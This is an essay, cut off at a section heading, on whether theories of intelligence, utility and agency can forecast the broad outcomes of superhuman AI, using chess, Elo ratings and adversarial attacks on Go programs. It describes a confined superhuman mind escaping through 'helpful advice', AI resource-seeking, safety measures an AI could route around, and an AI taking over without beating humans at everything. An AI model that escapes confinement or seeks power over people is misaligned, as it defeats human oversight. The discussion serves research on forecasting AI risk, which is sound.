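# Can theories of intelligence predict the broad outcomes of advanced AI without predicting its details?

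## What a coarse forecast is and which ideas it uses

Nobody can list in advance the actions that an artificial intelligence (AI) system more capable than any person would take. Some researchers argue that theories of intelligence, optimisation and agency still support forecasts of the broad result, such as which side wins a contest or whether the system seeks resources. A coarse forecast is a prediction of this kind, which gives a broad feature of what happens and leaves the steps open. The usual comparison is with chess, where a weak player cannot foresee a champion's moves but can say who will win. Critics answer that such forecasts are empty, depend on assumptions nobody has shown to hold for real AI systems, or are wrong.

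The dispute took shape around *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay that the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote for a NASA symposium. Vinge expected technology to produce minds greater than human, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded". He argued by analogy with the gap between animals and humans. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans run "what if" simulations in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that ran such simulations at far higher speeds would, he thought, open a similar gap between themselves and humans. Science-fiction writers had noticed the problem first, because their attempts to extrapolate kept running into "an opaque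 wall across the future".

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), distinguished a modest and a strong view of how superhuman minds would limit prediction. In the modest version, minds greater than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction. In the strong version, a person would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, so the future after its arrival is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky named Vinge as an advocate of the strong version, but Vinge's own writing fits the modest one better. In a mailing-list debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge claimed only that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than before. He then ranked several scenarios by likelihood, while admitting that he had no business doing so.

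Even Vinge's 1993 essay contains forecasts about superhuman minds. To argue that nobody could safely confine such a mind, he described a person confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that, over some years of the person's own time, the person would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set the person free. Vinge predicted the escape without saying what the advice would be.

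In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) presents an argument for the strong version as a proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. That person could then make the same decisions and would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition. The conclusion covers only specific actions, and Yampolskiy allows that better-than-random prediction remains possible. The argument does not extend to outcomes, because a person can predict that a locksmith will open a door without being able to pick the lock.

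A system that is unpredictable in detail can still have predictable large-scale behaviour, and this is true even of some systems with no mind. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by a fixed rule. For some automata, the only way to find the exact state after a million steps is to run all million steps. Israeli and Goldenfeld built simpler automata that reproduced the large-scale behaviour of such processes without the small-scale detail. Their result does not settle whether the effects of a powerful AI system can be simplified in the same way.

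Hal Finney made the same point with a simpler example in the 1998 debate. He granted that people may stand to superhuman minds as insects stand to people, but said that insects do predict people in a limited way. A butterfly avoids large animals, and since some humans do try to catch butterflies, its instinct contains a correct model of the one thing about humans that matters to it. The comparison is less encouraging than Finney made it sound, because evolution shaped that instinct over a very long history among large animals. People have no such history with minds above their own, so they have to base their predictions on theory or on the behaviour of weaker systems.

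### What gives a coarse forecast content

A forecaster can always be right by being vague enough. A coarse forecast has content only if it excludes outcomes that could have happened and does better than a simple baseline, such as a past frequency or a trend line.

The claim that an AI system will do whatever best serves its goals rules out nothing if the forecaster infers those goals afterwards from what the system did, because any behaviour would fit. The claim that next year's AI systems will use more computing power than this year's is better, since it could turn out false. But anyone who extends the trend line would predict the same thing, so its success wouldn't support a theory that intelligent systems seek resources. Such a theory gains support when it makes a correct prediction that differs from the trend.

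Two early replies to Vinge, both of which Yampolskiy quotes, show what content looks like. Michael Nielsen, a quantum theorist, thought it ridiculous to claim that nobody could make useful predictions about a world with dominant AI, and proposed to start by using the laws of physics to rule out possibilities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom went further and predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He did not say how it would travel, but his prediction still has plenty of content, because a superintelligence that stayed on Earth would prove it wrong. However, there is no prospect of testing it soon, which is a common problem with forecasts about systems that do not exist yet.

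### Agents, goals and utility

Most of these forecasts treat the AI system as an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions based on the results it expects. An agent values a final goal for its own sake and pursues an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of filling out tax returns. Nobody has a natural drive to do this, but people with very different aims do it because failing to would cause trouble that interferes with those aims. An observer can therefore predict that someone will fill out a tax return without knowing their final goals.

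To make "goal" precise, theorists use a utility function, an assignment of numbers to outcomes that represents how an agent ranks them and how strongly. Only the relative gaps matter: doubling every number, or adding five to each, would change no choice. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average utility of its possible outcomes *o*, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

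Suppose a delivery robot can take the main road, which gets 8 parcels delivered for certain, or a shortcut, which gets 10 delivered with probability 0.7 and only 2 with probability 0.3. If its utility is the number of parcels delivered, the main road has an expected utility of 8 and the shortcut has 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, so a robot that maximises expected utility takes the main road. If the robot instead believes that the shortcut gets all 10 delivered with probability 0.8, the shortcut's expected utility rises to 8.4 and the robot takes it. The robot also takes the shortcut if the probability stays at 0.7 but its goal changes, so that delivering all 10 parcels counts for 1 and anything less counts for 0. The shortcut then has an expected utility of 0.7 and the main road has 0.

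To predict the route, an observer needs to know the robot's options, beliefs and utilities, and an error about any of these can reverse the answer. Predicting whether the robot will leave the depot takes much less information, because it leaves in all three versions. Coarse forecasts about AI similarly try to predict outcomes that depend less on such details.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on which final goal it could have, so we can't fill in an unknown utility function by assuming that a very intelligent agent would also be wise or kind. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which an agent could use to calculate digits of pi or count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows some weak exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal,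 and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover moral truths, and that these would move it to act well. David Hume held that beliefs motivate no one without some desire, and if he was right, the objection fails. Bostrom also has replies that don't depend on Hume's view. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override the moral belief, or might be highly intelligent without acquiring that belief. Even if some moral facts motivate everyone who fully grasps them, an agent could be superb at planning and still be unable to grasp them. This last reply depends on Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence. A critic can still argue that planning skill and moral understanding develop together in practice, but that claim about how minds come about needs its own evidence.

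The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, so it assigns no probability to any goal. Bostrom also thought that a goal like calculating pi would be easier to build into a machine than human-like values, but the thesis does not depend on this. He made that engineering guess in 2012, before there were language models that learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

### Three routes to a prediction

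Bostrom describes three ways a forecaster could predict something about a superintelligence even if intelligence does not determine goals. He rejects the inference from that premise to the strong reading of Vinge, on which nothing about a superintelligence is predictable.

One is competent design. If the builders can give a system a goal that it pursues stably, the forecaster can predict that it will pursue that goal, and that it will do so more resourcefully the more intelligent it is. In principle, the forecaster can predict this before the system exists, but has to know who will build it, what they will want, and that they will succeed in giving it that goal rather than a similar one. Their success is much harder to establish than their intentions, which they can announce. If they fail, the forecast describes only what they hoped the system would do.

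Prediction by inheritance applies to whole brain emulations, which are minds that engineers copy from a human brain in fine detail. An emulation might keep the original person's motives even after upgrades made it superintelligent. The forecaster needs to know what those motives were, how faithful the copy is and how the upgrades affect it. Bostrom warns that the copying or the upgrades could easily corrupt the original values. A language model that learns from human text is not a copy of this kind. It may pick up human-like motives from the text, but Bostrom's argument for inheritance is no reason to assume it does.

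The remaining method relies on convergent instrumental reasons, which are reasons to pursue subgoals, such as survival and resources, that help with a wide range of final goals. It suits cases where the forecaster knows almost nothing about the final goal. The forecaster must still know that the system is an agent with goals, that it is intelligent enough to recognise what would serve them, and that its situation makes the subgoal worth pursuing. Bostrom expects this method to become more useful as intelligence rises, since a more intelligent agent is more likely to see the reasons that apply to it. He does not claim to know which particular actions it would take, because a superintelligence could pursue a familiar subgoal in ways that would not occur to any human.

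### Why a strong theorem can yield a weak forecast

Each of these routes gives a conditional result. *If* the builders are competent, or the copy is faithful, or the system is an agent of the right sort, *then* a certain outcome is likely. To get from there to a plain forecast one has to say how likely the "if" is, and what happens otherwise. Write O for the outcome and A for the theory's assumption. Probability theory then gives

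P(O) = P(O | A) P(A) + P(O | not A) P(not A)

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) used this formula against overconfident safety reports, with A standing for "the argument is sound". Suppose a report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe given a flaw, the probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of that probability comes from the possibility that the experts made a mistake. They also point out that the same doubt lowers very high estimates, which is the direction that matters for a theorem about powerful AI.

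Take some invented but not unreasonable numbers. A theory implies that a powerful system will almost certainly seek resources, so P(O | A) = 0.95. The chance that real systems satisfy its assumption is P(A) = 0.3. If they do not, the outcome happens anyway with probability 0.1. Then

P(O) = 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.285 + 0.07 = 0.355

The theorem makes outcome O nearly certain if assumption A holds, but the forecast for O is only about one in three because P(A) is 0.3. Better mathematics that raised P(O | A) from 0.95 to 1 would move the forecast only to 0.37, while evidence that doubled P(A) to 0.6 would move it to 0.61. For a theory in this position, finding out whether actual systems meet the assumption is far more useful than sharpening the proof.

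People on both sides tend to forget the term P(O | not A). Refuting a theory does not show that its prediction is false. A system with no stable goals of its own might still gather resources because its owners instruct it to. If that made P(O | not A) as high as 0.6, P(O) would be 0.705. The forecast would then be fairly strong, but mostly for reasons outside the theory. If O is just as likely without A as with it, the theory adds nothing to the forecast.

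Ord and colleagues also split A into three parts: whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model adequately applies it to the case, and whether the calculations are correct. They treat calculation errors as independent of the other two parts, so P(A) = P(theory) × P(model | theory) × P(calculations). In the AI case, the theory might be that capable agents maximise expected utility, the model might be that a particular kind of trained system is such an agent, and the calculations would be the proof. With values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.99, the product is 0.297. Even if checking the proof made it certain to be correct, the product would only rise to 0.3.

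Their use of "adequate" favours coarse forecasts, because a theory need only predict the relevant features at the required precision, even if it is wrong in other respects. Newtonian mechanics, for example, is false but accurate enough for many purposes. A climate model that gets global temperature right but local temperature wrong is adequate for some questions and useless for others. A forecaster who predicts less detail lowers the standard the theory must meet, which can raise P(A), but the forecast must still rule out enough to be worth making.

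A second argument for the same outcome can reduce the remaining doubt if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 0.7 chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 0.49. Bostrom's routes reduce doubt less than the same number of independent arguments would. Prediction from competent design and prediction from convergent reasons both depend on the assumption that the system steadily pursues some final goal, so both fail if a real system does not.

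## Predicting the outcome from a known goal and superior skill

The chess comparison is the easiest coarse forecast to analyse, because the stronger player's goal is known. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky asked what he should expect to see if Garry Kasparov was a better player than another grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky was too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. He could only guess that either man would play the best move Yudkowsky himself could find, so in any given position his guess would be the same for both. Believing that Kasparov was better would change none of his predictions about moves, so the belief seems to contain no real knowledge.

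He answered that the belief predicts a final position that is a win for Kasparov, not a draw or a win for Mr. G. The prediction is vague because a vast number of positions count as wins for Kasparov, but a vast number of others would refute it. The larger he thinks the skill gap is, the more probability he puts on a Kasparov win.

The same reasoning applies outside chess. Yudkowsky imagines being in an unfamiliar city, where a friend is driving him to the airport. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at each intersection, but he is confident that they will arrive. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of the city. An astronomer who wants to forecast the planets' movements precisely, by contrast, has to start from their current positions and run a model forward step by step. Yudkowsky doesn't need to know the starting point, but he does need to know that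 his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett analysed this kind of prediction decades earlier. His 1971 article "Intentional Systems" described three ways to predict a chess computer. From the physical stance, you work out what its circuits will do from the laws of physics. From the design stance, you assume that it works as its programmers intended, much as you predict that an alarm clock will ring at the hour you set. From the intentional stance, you treat it as a rational player that knows the position and wants to win, and you expect the move such a player would choose. Dennett thought that, in practice, even the programmers had no hope of predicting the best programs from the first two stances. The intentional stance requires only that treating the computer as if it had a mind gives good predictions, whether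 or not it has one.

Dennett's forecaster tries to predict the machine's next move, and can do so only as well as he or she plays chess. Yudkowsky's forecaster makes the same assumption about the machine's goal but predicts the result instead of the move. Neither forecast requires the machine to be perfectly rational. Chess has too many continuations for even Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, to examine them all. As Dennett wrote in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*, both Deep Blue and Kasparov pruned their searches by taking calculated risks.

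The reason for not trying to predict the exact move is called Vinge's Principle. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an article in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, states that a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in any domain too complicated for perfect play. As in Yampolskiy's proof, anyone who always knew where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. People who build a superhuman chess program therefore have to approve its design without knowing exactly which moves it will make, and an AI system that designs its own successor has to approve that design without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

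A reader of the Arbital article objected that a patient person could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper to predict every move. That is true in principle, but it would take impossibly long, so the moves are unpredictable only to people who can't carry out the machine's computation. Some of a strong player's moves are also easy to guess. Regan's *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine* describes a statistical model that estimates the probability of each move from the player's rating and how a chess engine values the move relative to the alternatives. When one move clearly stands out, a correct guess is weak evidence of anything, because most players would find that move. Guessing is hard when many moves look about equally good.

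As a chess program gets stronger, a human opponent becomes less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. This is called Vingean uncertainty. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply it to AI in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It. They could not predict the moves of the chess engine Stockfish 17 in a match against them, but they could easily predict the winner. They expect the same of an AI that steers events in the real world, with its actions becoming harder to predict and the outcome easier to predict as it gets smarter. The comparison assumes that the AI has a goal, and a forecaster must know that goal to predict the outcome.

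### Why identical move predictions give opposite forecasts

A thought experiment about a machine called RandomBlue separates predicting a chess player's moves from predicting the outcome of the game. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down a probability for every legal move. RandomBlue picks its move at random using your probabilities, so if you gave a knight move 30%, it plays that move 30% of the time. In any position, your prediction of RandomBlue's next move is therefore the same as your prediction of Deep Blue's. But you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to do much better against RandomBlue.

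You also react differently to surprises. If Deep Blue makes a move that you gave a low probability, you conclude that the move is probably better than you thought, since Deep Blue chose it over the move you liked. If RandomBlue makes the same move, you conclude that it happened to draw a bad one.

A small invented game illustrates the difference between predicting a player's moves and predicting the outcome. The player makes five moves, each chosen from 20 options, and only one of the 20⁵ = 3,200,000 possible sequences wins. You know these rules, but the options all look equally good to you, so you give each one a 5% chance at every step, whether the player chooses at random or is an expert who knows the winning sequence. You can still predict that the expert will win every game and that the random player will win, on average, once in 3.2 million games.

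To get the chance of a win, add up over all sequences *s* the chance that the player chooses *s* multiplied by the chance that *s* wins, given that this player chose it:

P(win) = Σ P(plays *s*) × P(*s* wins | plays *s*)

P(plays *s*) is 1 in 3.2 million for both players. The random player's choice is no evidence about whether the sequence wins, so the second factor is also 1 in 3.2 million, and the sum is 1 in 3.2 million. For the expert, the second factor is 1, because the expert only ever plays the winning sequence, so the sum is 1. You assign the same probabilities to both players' moves, and the sums differ only because the expert's choice is evidence about which sequence wins and the random player's is not.

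A forecaster who could work out every consequence of the rules would already know which sequence wins, so she could learn nothing new about it from anyone's choice. She would give the expert's next move 100% instead of 5%. If she did give two players the same probabilities at every step, she would have to give them the same chance of winning. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the rules of chess settle what follows from every move, but no human can trace all of it, so when a better player's move surprises you, you learn a fact about chess.

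Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) used an earlier version of RandomBlue, with Kasparov in place of Deep Blue. Readers raised several objections, including that the random player would make terrible moves only if the forecaster had given them too much probability. If the forecaster was certain that Kasparov would never play a particular opening move, they should give it zero probability, and the random player would never play it either. But a weak player cannot recognise most of the moves that Kasparov would reject, and the small probabilities given to those moves add up over a game. If the forecaster gives losing blunders a total probability of 1% at each turn, a random player that makes 40 moves per game will blunder in about a third of its games, since 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33.

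Another reader imagined a random player that chooses moves according to Kasparov's own probabilities for what he would play, and expected it to be extremely strong. So the random player's weakness comes from the ignorance of whoever assigned the probabilities. If that person had solved chess, the random player would be as good as the original player.

A third reader pointed out that an opponent who moves completely at random is also unpredictable, and that you can confidently expect to beat them. So a system's ability to surprise you is not evidence that it will achieve its goals. You need a separate reason to think its surprising actions serve a goal.

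The expert in the invented game never errs, which makes the forecast look safer than such forecasts usually are. An expert who finds the right move 99% of the time would win 95% of games that require five correct moves in a row, but only 37% of games that require a hundred. Many real tasks are more forgiving. A driver who takes a wrong turn can go round the block, so the passenger can still expect to arrive after several mistakes. A forecast about a long AI plan depends heavily on whether the AI could notice and repair its errors.

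### Measuring the difference in skill

Chess players measure the difference with Elo ratings, which organisers update from the results of games. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, a lead of 400 gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. Because draws count as half, an expected score of 0.64 does not necessarily mean a 64% chance of winning. A player can average 0.64 over 100 games by winning 64 and losing 36, or by winning 28 and drawing 72.

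Deep Blue beat Kasparov only narrowly in 1997. *Chess and Informatics*, a set of slides on the history of computer chess, records the score as 3.5 to 2.5, an average of 0.58 per game for Deep Blue. By the formula, that is a rating lead of about 60 points. Six games are too few to establish a rating, but the result gave little reason to be certain who would win a seventh.

Measurements of skill also go out of date when one side is improving. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet the AI researchers John McCarthy and Allen Newell $1,000 that no computer would defeat him by 1978. He won the deciding match 4.5 to 1.5, though he lost a game. Ten years later, programs were beating grandmasters.

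The formula can also predict games between people who have never met. Its odds form is E/(1 − E) = 10^(d/400), so adding rating differences multiplies the odds. If Ann's odds against Bob are 10 to 1 and Bob's odds against Carol are 10 to 1, Ann's odds against Carol should be 100 to 1. This only works if skill is transitive, meaning that players who beat stronger opponents can generally beat weaker ones too.

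Yudkowsky's *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025) is a short story about whether one number can represent skill. Mr. Humman, a small-town chess player, thinks he has a 40% chance against a visiting International Master. Tessa, a young woman, tells him that such a master is rated at least 2400, so he would need a rating of about 2330 to have that chance, and his is far below that. Humman replies that no single number could sum up a player. He says that players differ in which tactics they are good at, and that he once lost to a weaker player because he had slept badly.

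Tessa agrees that a player's skill doesn't come from a single number in their head. A rating summarises results, and the results between clearly unequal players happen to be consistent. She pictures an arrow for every chess position, showing which of two players would probably make the better move there and by how much. The arrows vary, but if 90% of them favour the same player, that player will usually win. A bad night's sleep is one reason Humman beats his weaker rival 75% of the time rather than always.

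One commenter thought this begged the question, because how good a move is can depend on the opponent. A move might work against cautious players and fail against aggressive ones. apriiori's *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (2025) develops the objection in a sequel to the story. Elite players study their next opponent and may choose an opening they expect that opponent to be unprepared for, even if an engine rates it 0.3 pawns worse. In very fast games, some accept a drop of half a pawn or more in the engine's rating to reach a complicated position they expect to handle better. Someone could, in principle, memorise a winning line against an engine that always answers the same moves in the same way.

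These examples are good reasons to doubt that Tessa's arrows describe what skill is. They are much weaker reasons to doubt that ratings predict results, since a rating is based on past results and so already includes whatever a player gains by preparation. apriiori accepts that Elo ratings work most of the time, and is confident that an AI far beyond humanity's abilities is possible in principle. A clever choice of opening could decide a game between players 50 points apart, but Mr. Humman's favourite opening won't keep him from losing to an International Master.

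### Mistakes that nobody can point to in advance

An agent's superior skill also lets a forecaster predict something about its mistakes. According to Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an agent is efficient relative to you, within a domain, if it makes no errors that you can systematically predict. The model is the price of a heavily traded share. The price may well be wrong, and it may crash next month, but you can't say in which direction it is wrong, because traders would already have used any easy way to tell and moved the price.

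Arbital applies the same standard to beliefs. A superintelligence would not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star. But you should not expect its estimate to be 10% too high, because it could follow whatever reasoning led you to expect that and correct the estimate.

Instrumental efficiency is the equivalent for plans, meaning that you cannot identify a better way for the agent to reach its goal than the one it takes. Suppose someone claims that an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would follow a plan that yields a million of them, and you think of one that yields two million. You can conclude that the AI won't follow the first plan, unless yours has a hidden flaw or the first is better than it looks. The AI may not follow your plan either, because it may have a third that is better than both. For the same reason, a safety measure that works only if the AI misses a loophole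 its designers have already noticed would be useless against an efficient AI.

Efficiency is much more demanding than being better on average. Arbital regards a modern chess program as efficient relative to an ordinary person, who will never find a real improvement on its moves, but not relative to a grandmaster with hours to study the position, who may be right that a particular move was a mistake. Markets don't have this property either, since they set prices and do not choose plans. Corporations fall well short of it, as shown by how often a company's share price jumps when it fires a chief executive whom investors had considered a mistake for years.

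A commenter on the article offered a short proof that a superintelligence would be efficient at everything. If humans could predict an error in its judgments, the superintelligence could predict it too, because it is better than humans at predicting errors, including its own. It would then correct the error, so humans could not have predicted it after all. The weak point is the premise that it is better than humans at predicting its own errors in every domain. A system could be far better than people at most tasks and still make some errors that people can predict and it cannot.

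Another commenter objected on similar grounds that people usually discuss AI systems that are smarter than humans in some ways, while efficiency requires them to be at least as smart in every way that matters to the task. Such systems could be both dangerous and valuable without being efficient. The reply under the article was that efficiency is indeed often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs, but is a quick answer to people who imagine a very capable AI making a mistake that they can see themselves. That defence is reasonable only in domains where the AI has already shown that nobody can find its mistakes. If a system writes excellent software but is bad at judging whether people believe what it tells them, you may be able to predict how a plan that needs both skills will fail.

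### Where the stronger player does not win

The chess forecast needs a known goal, a measured advantage in skill, a game in which skill can make a difference, and a typical opponent. Removing these conditions one at a time shows how much each matters.

The goal is easy to overlook in chess because players normally try to win. apriiori imagines a society in which one of the most famous players chooses moves by a code based on the digits of π. This takes an astonishing memory but doesn't help the player win. Observers would be badly wrong if they judged the player's intelligence from the results or predicted the results from the intelligence. In Yudkowsky's story, the visiting master defends where he could attack so that the local players have longer to learn. He still wins, but someone who assumed that he wanted to win quickly would expect shorter games.

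Tic-tac-toe has almost no room for skill. Any careful adult can learn to draw every game, so a superintelligence playing that adult would do no better than another careful adult. Checkers is more complicated, but a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer announced in 2007 that it had solved the game and that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. A program with the solution never loses, and it wins if its opponent makes a mistake, as most human players do.

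Even perfect play does not determine the result against an imperfect opponent. A commenter on Yudkowsky's story described two chess programs that never make a move that worsens their position under perfect play. One chooses, from the remaining moves, those that humans are likely to answer wrongly. The other offers a draw whenever perfect play would lead to one and, if the opponent refuses, steers towards positions with the fewest chances to err. If chess is a draw with perfect play, which nobody has proved, neither program can lose. The first would beat humans every time, while the second would always draw with them. The commenter thought the second might never reach a rating of 1000, a beginner's level.

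Chess games at odds, in which the stronger side starts without some of its pieces, test whether skill can make up for a shortage of resources. Ratings don't measure this, because they come from games in which both sides start with the same pieces. When a player rated about 1100 played Stockfish at various odds, one observer had put the amateur's chances at 50% if Stockfish gave up a queen and a rook, but at 1% if it gave up only the queen. The observer then complained that the test was unfair, because the amateur had prepared strategies for these odds while Stockfish's network had no training on such starting positions.

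Stockfish is also handicapped in these games because, like other ordinary engines, it chooses its moves on the assumption that the opponent will reply about as well as it would itself. When it is a queen down, it therefore evaluates nearly every move as losing and has little basis for choosing the one that would confuse a human. Programmers have since trained versions of another engine, Leela, to play with missing pieces against weaker opponents, and these are much harder for humans to beat at the same odds. So with the same lead in skill, a player can overcome a larger deficit if it has practised playing from behind. Odds games are a closer comparison than ordinary chess to a conflict with an AI system, because humans would presumably start that conflict with more resources.

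The most damaging evidence comes from Go, a board game in which players capture groups of stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary program only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to see how it would respond in any position, but had no access to its internal workings. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, yet the adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

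The first successful attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It worked only when KataGo did little or no search. After the researchers blocked this attack and retrained the adversary, it learned a better one, in which it led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. The adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, far more than it needs to surpass every human. Human experts learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help.

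The adversary beats KataGo but is a terrible Go player that loses to amateurs, who lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo. No set of ratings can describe this circle, because each player would need a higher rating than the one it beats. If you calculated the adversary's rating only from its games with KataGo, its 97% score would put it about 600 points above KataGo, and you would confidently predict that it would beat every amateur easily. The circle that Wang and colleagues found includes a program far stronger than any human, although Czarnecki and colleagues had argued in 2020 that such circles become less important as players get stronger.

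It also refutes the idea that superhuman skill makes a system efficient. An amateur who could not spot an error by KataGo in ordinary games can see that the ring is in danger when KataGo does not, and can predict the mistake before it happens.

Better defences have helped only partly. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In one, KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training, and the resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. In another, the researchers ran nine rounds in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other. Newly trained adversaries beat both defences in other ways.

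| Defence | New attack | Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions (network of December 2023) | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions (network of December 2023) | Ring capture | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on attack positions (network of May 2024) | Ring capture with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
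| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring capture by an adversary trained from an early starting point | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring capture by the final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |

The 81% attack took less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defended program. For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the network design was causing the weakness. The new program played at a professional level but also lost to ring captures. The researchers suspect the cause is self-play, the usual training method, in which a program plays only against copies of itself and may never encounter the positions that would expose its mistake. The defences did make attacks harder, since the win rates at high search are lower than the original 97%. But the rating-based forecast still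 failed completely, because an opponent won 42% of games against a program of this strength.

The adversary played a huge number of games against a fixed copy of KataGo that never learned from its losses, so these results don't show that weaker players can generally beat stronger ones. An opponent who doesn't know about the weakness will lose to KataGo, as ratings predict. The forecast fails when the opponent has had the chance to search for a weakness, and a forecaster can't foresee that failure from average results alone.

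### From the chessboard to the world

A forecaster can accept all this about games and still doubt that it applies to AI in the world. Chess has fixed rules, a short list of legal moves, an agreed definition of winning, and enough games to rate every player. The master in Yudkowsky's story concedes that Humman must know many things he does not, but says that in "the smaller universe of chess" one player can simply be better than another. The wider world involves many different skills, and there is no rating for how well someone gets what they want in it.

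Tessa responds to this objection by arguing that if the variety of skills meant that no mind could be better overall than a human's, it would also mean that humans are not smarter than squirrels. She adds that an AI would not need to beat every human at every mental contest to take over the world. This is a good reply to the claim that general superiority is impossible, but a forecaster cannot use it to estimate how large an advantage a particular AI system has, or how large an advantage would be enough.

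The lack of fixed rules could help either side. An AI system with more options than a chess player has more ways to use its skill, including ways that nobody has thought to block. If it was at a disadvantage, it could wait until its position improved, which a chess player who is a queen down cannot do. People could switch the system off, bring in allies or refuse to play. They could also look for weaknesses in a fixed copy of it, as the Go researchers did, though the system might look for weaknesses in people too. Some outcomes, such as the weather a month from now, may depend on details too fine for any agent to measure or control.

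A forecaster can sometimes manage without a skill rating, as the trip to the airport shows. The passenger has probably never seen his friend's driving record, but he knows from many similar trips that drivers who live in a city almost always find its airport. For an AI system, the nearest substitute is its record on similar tasks. If the forecast is about whether it would succeed against people trying to stop it, that record needs to include such opposition. Without such a record, the prediction that "it will win because it is smarter" depends on a guess about how far its skill extends. And if nobody knows the system's goal, a forecaster with a perfect measure of its skill still could not say what outcome would count as winning.

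## Whether capable systems must act as if they had consistent goals

Forecasters who do not know an AI system's goal usually assume only that it has some goal and pursues it consistently. In formal work, this becomes the assumption that the system maximises expected utility. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, relies on this assumption to prove results about power, and calls it "undeniably a substantive assumption". The assumption leaves the agent's final goals open, since an agent could maximise the expected number of paperclips or of happy children. But it requires the agent to choose by a fixed ranking of the futures its options lead to, regardless of what other options are available or what it chose in the past.

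Many people don't act as if they had consistent goals, and it isn't obvious that a machine would. The main reason to expect it is the coherence argument. According to this argument, an agent that doesn't act like an expected-utility maximiser will accept avoidable losses, and a capable agent won't keep accepting them.

### Four conditions on preferences

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when an agent's choices amount to maximising expected utility. Their agent chooses between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Its preferences have to meet four conditions, known as axioms:

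- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds, whatever C is.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.

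An agent meets all four if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every lottery as the agent does.

Continuity provides a way to find the numbers. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas and bananas to cherries, and we set the apple's utility at 1 and the cherry's at 0. If the agent is indifferent between a banana and a gamble with a 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of a cherry, the banana's utility is 0.7. We can then predict that the agent would rather have a banana than toss a coin for an apple or a cherry, because the coin toss has an expected utility of only 0.5. With 100 outcomes, 100 numbers determine the agent's preferences between all 4,950 pairs, and between any lotteries over those outcomes.

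The theorem establishes when such a summary of an agent's choices exists, but it gives no reason to think that a clever machine would meet the axioms.

### Pumping money out of an agent

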